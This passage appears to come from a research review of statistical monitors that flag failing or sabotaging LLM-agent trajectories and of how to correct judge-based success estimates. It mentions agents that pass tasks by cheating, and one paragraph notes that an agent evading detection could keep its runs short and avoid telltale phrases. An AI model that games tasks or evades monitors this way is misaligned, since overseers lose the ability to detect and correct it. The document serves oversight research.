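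In practice the chances have to be estimated, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to predict from the scores so far whether the trajectory will succeed. If 60% of trajectories succeed and the classifier gives this one a 30% chance of success, the evidence is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5. Estimation errors make the bets slightly unfair, which is probably why false alarms exceeded the limit on four of six datasets when they used a variant of Ville's threshold directly. E-valuator therefore takes its threshold from the highest evidence in each successful calibration trajectory, which works even with poor estimates.

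This kept false alarms within the limit on all six datasets, which covered mathematics problems and question answering. On one of them, at a limit of 40%, E-valuator detected 78% of failing trajectories with 31% false alarms. Setting a threshold from the maxima of the raw scores detected only 36%, with 12% false alarms. The betting evidence is therefore useful for detection even when the guarantee comes from calibration. But a 40% limit is far too loose for an alarm that interrupts people. The trajectories were also short, and on that dataset E-valuator detected failures after 3.2 steps on average. With 200 steps, it would need a classifier for nearly every step, and the classifiers for later steps would have fewer trajectories to train on.

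CURA also has a betting version, but its bets may not be fair. It turns each step's suspicion score into a *p-value*, roughly the share of steps in successful runs that look at least as suspicious, and bets that the p-values will be small. For the bets to be fair, the probability of a p-value at or below any threshold must not exceed that threshold, whatever the earlier steps were. Kumar and colleagues assert that the evidence meets the condition for Ville's inequality, but they do not prove that the p-values remain valid given the earlier steps. The standard proof for such p-values assumes that the order of the observations carries no information, but the order of steps in a task does.

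The design of the signals is another reason for doubt, because it should make suspicious steps cluster even in successful runs. One signal averages the last ten steps, so its values at neighbouring steps share nine of their ten inputs. Another is a moving average of how new the screens are.

The measured false-alarm rate was 9.7% with the limit set at 10%, but with 290 successful runs, the true rate could be almost 14%. Tests with fair bets often stay well below their limit, so a rate this close to it also isn't very reassuring. These concerns don't apply to CURA's main alarm, because its threshold comes from whole runs.

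*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that not every bet has to be fair. In its test, the chance of a flag given the earlier steps may exceed the assumed rate at some steps, as long as its average over all steps so far does not. If this chance is 15% at one step and 5% at the next in the example above, the average multipliers are 1.22 and 0.78. Their product is 0.95, so the two bets together still lose slightly. If a fraction ε_0 of successful trajectories break this condition on the average, the limit on false alarms rises from α to α + ε_0. With perfectly repeating flags, the 10% of trajectories with flags break it, so the limit is 15%, above the true false alarm rate of 10%.

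The monitor is a set of readable rules. A search algorithm combines simple conditions, such as "the agent repeated an action and the tool returned an error", into rules that flag many steps of failing runs and few steps of successful ones. Chen and colleagues tested this method with a small coding agent on 300 real software problems. They used 180 runs to learn the rules and 120 to evaluate them.

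Even the best rules flagged many steps in successful runs. From step 50 on, the share of steps flagged so far never exceeded 68% in 31 of the 34 successful learning runs, and it never fell below 88% in 59 of the 146 failing ones. Chen and colleagues set the assumed rate halfway between these two limits, at 78%. Each flagged step then multiplies the evidence by only 1.066, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.768. The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 100, which takes at least 73 flagged steps.

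In the evaluation, the test stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, and reduced text processing by 34%. The false-alarm rate of 13.6% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 35%.

The theoretical guarantee is also weak at this sample size. Chen and colleagues use the same runs to learn the rules and calibrate the test, so their proof requires that swapping training runs for similar ones usually changes the results very little. Even if the rules were perfectly stable, the simplified form of their bound would allow a false alarm rate of about 34% with 34 successful runs and 90% confidence, before adding the part that comes from betting.

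### Misses and mislabelled trajectories

A monitor that never raises an alarm meets every limit on false alarms. CURA's guarantee doesn't cover misses, and neither does E-valuator's in its usual form. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a developer can swap the roles of acceptable and unacceptable trajectories to limit misses instead. But a 5% limit on misses at 95% confidence would require at least 59 unacceptable trajectories that resemble the future ones. Nobody has that many examples of a rare kind of sabotage, and staged examples may look different from real ones. *Learn then Bet* limits misses as well as false alarms, but in its experiment Chen and colleagues allowed 60% of failing runs to fall outside the condition for detection.

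CURA's detection rate varied widely by type of task. At the 10% limit, it caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It caught two of nine failures in the web browser and none of five in the media player and the word processor. These runs usually ended quickly and looked normal. An agent trying to avoid detection could imitate them by keeping its runs short and leaving out phrases that suggest trouble. Kumar and colleagues tested the monitor only on an agent that wasn't trying to evade it, and they advise against ever training an agent against it.

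Errors in the calibration labels can also cause misses. With 200 calibration trajectories and the threshold at the fifth-highest maximum, five cheating runs mislabelled as acceptable could have the five highest maximums. The threshold would then equal a cheating run's score, and the monitor would miss most cheating of that kind. The labels in all three studies recorded whether the agent solved the task, so a run that passed by cheating would count as a success.

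### When the agent changes

A threshold calibrated on one agent's trajectories may not work for another's. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one and kept the threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. They recommend recalibrating after every such change, which means collecting dozens or hundreds of new successful runs each time.

Recalibration can go wrong if the alarm stops runs. The company never finds out whether the stopped runs would have succeeded, so it can recalibrate only on runs whose maxima stayed below the old threshold. The new threshold will therefore be lower, and each round of recalibration will produce more false alarms. Letting a random share of flagged runs continue under supervision would avoid this.

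*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* works out what happens when a developer measures a judge's error rates on some trajectories and uses them to correct the success rate of a different agent. Let s_0 be the share of successful trajectories that the judge accepted in calibration and t_0 the share of failing ones that it rejected. For the new agent these shares are s and t, and its true success rate is θ. With enough data, the error in the corrected success rate approaches

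[θ(s − s_0) + (1 − θ)(t_0 − t)]/(s_0 + t_0 − 1)

Suppose that during calibration the judge accepted 90% of successes and rejected 80% of failures. The new agent succeeds half the time, but its successful trajectories are harder to follow, and the judge accepts only 70% of them. The error in the corrected success rate is 0.5 × (−0.2)/0.7 ≈ −0.14, so the estimate is 36% instead of 50%.

This can happen even if the judge treats identical trajectories identically. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts can make it worse. If the judge is right 60% of the time on one kind of trajectory and 40% on another, the majority of three independent verdicts is right 65% and 35% of the time, so the gap between the two kinds grows from 20 to 30 points.

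Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of trajectory requires many labels. In a simulation with 48 kinds, 600 labels covered only 21% of the new agent's trajectories adequately, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.19 on average. With 4,800 labels, it was still off by 0.08.

A random human audit of the new agent's own trajectories did much better. A model predicts the correct verdict for every trajectory, and people check a random 12% of them. Each difference between the human verdict and the prediction is divided by 0.12 to account for the trajectories nobody checked. The resulting estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, and in the simulation it was off by only about 0.02.

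A betting-based version of the audit lets the developer look at the results after every trajectory and stop at any time. In 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 trajectories each, ordinary 95% intervals recalculated after every trajectory contained the true success rate throughout in only 54% of audits. The betting version did so in 99.5%, although its intervals were wider. Its guarantee assumes a fixed agent and independently drawn tasks, so it no longer holds if the agent is updated.

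The main evidence for these corrections comes from a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents. The correction with fixed error rates never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 attempts, while estimates based on audits had average errors below 0.003. A test on real agents with live judges, not yet run, is due to begin with a preregistered experiment on whether trajectory length itself changes a judge's error rates.
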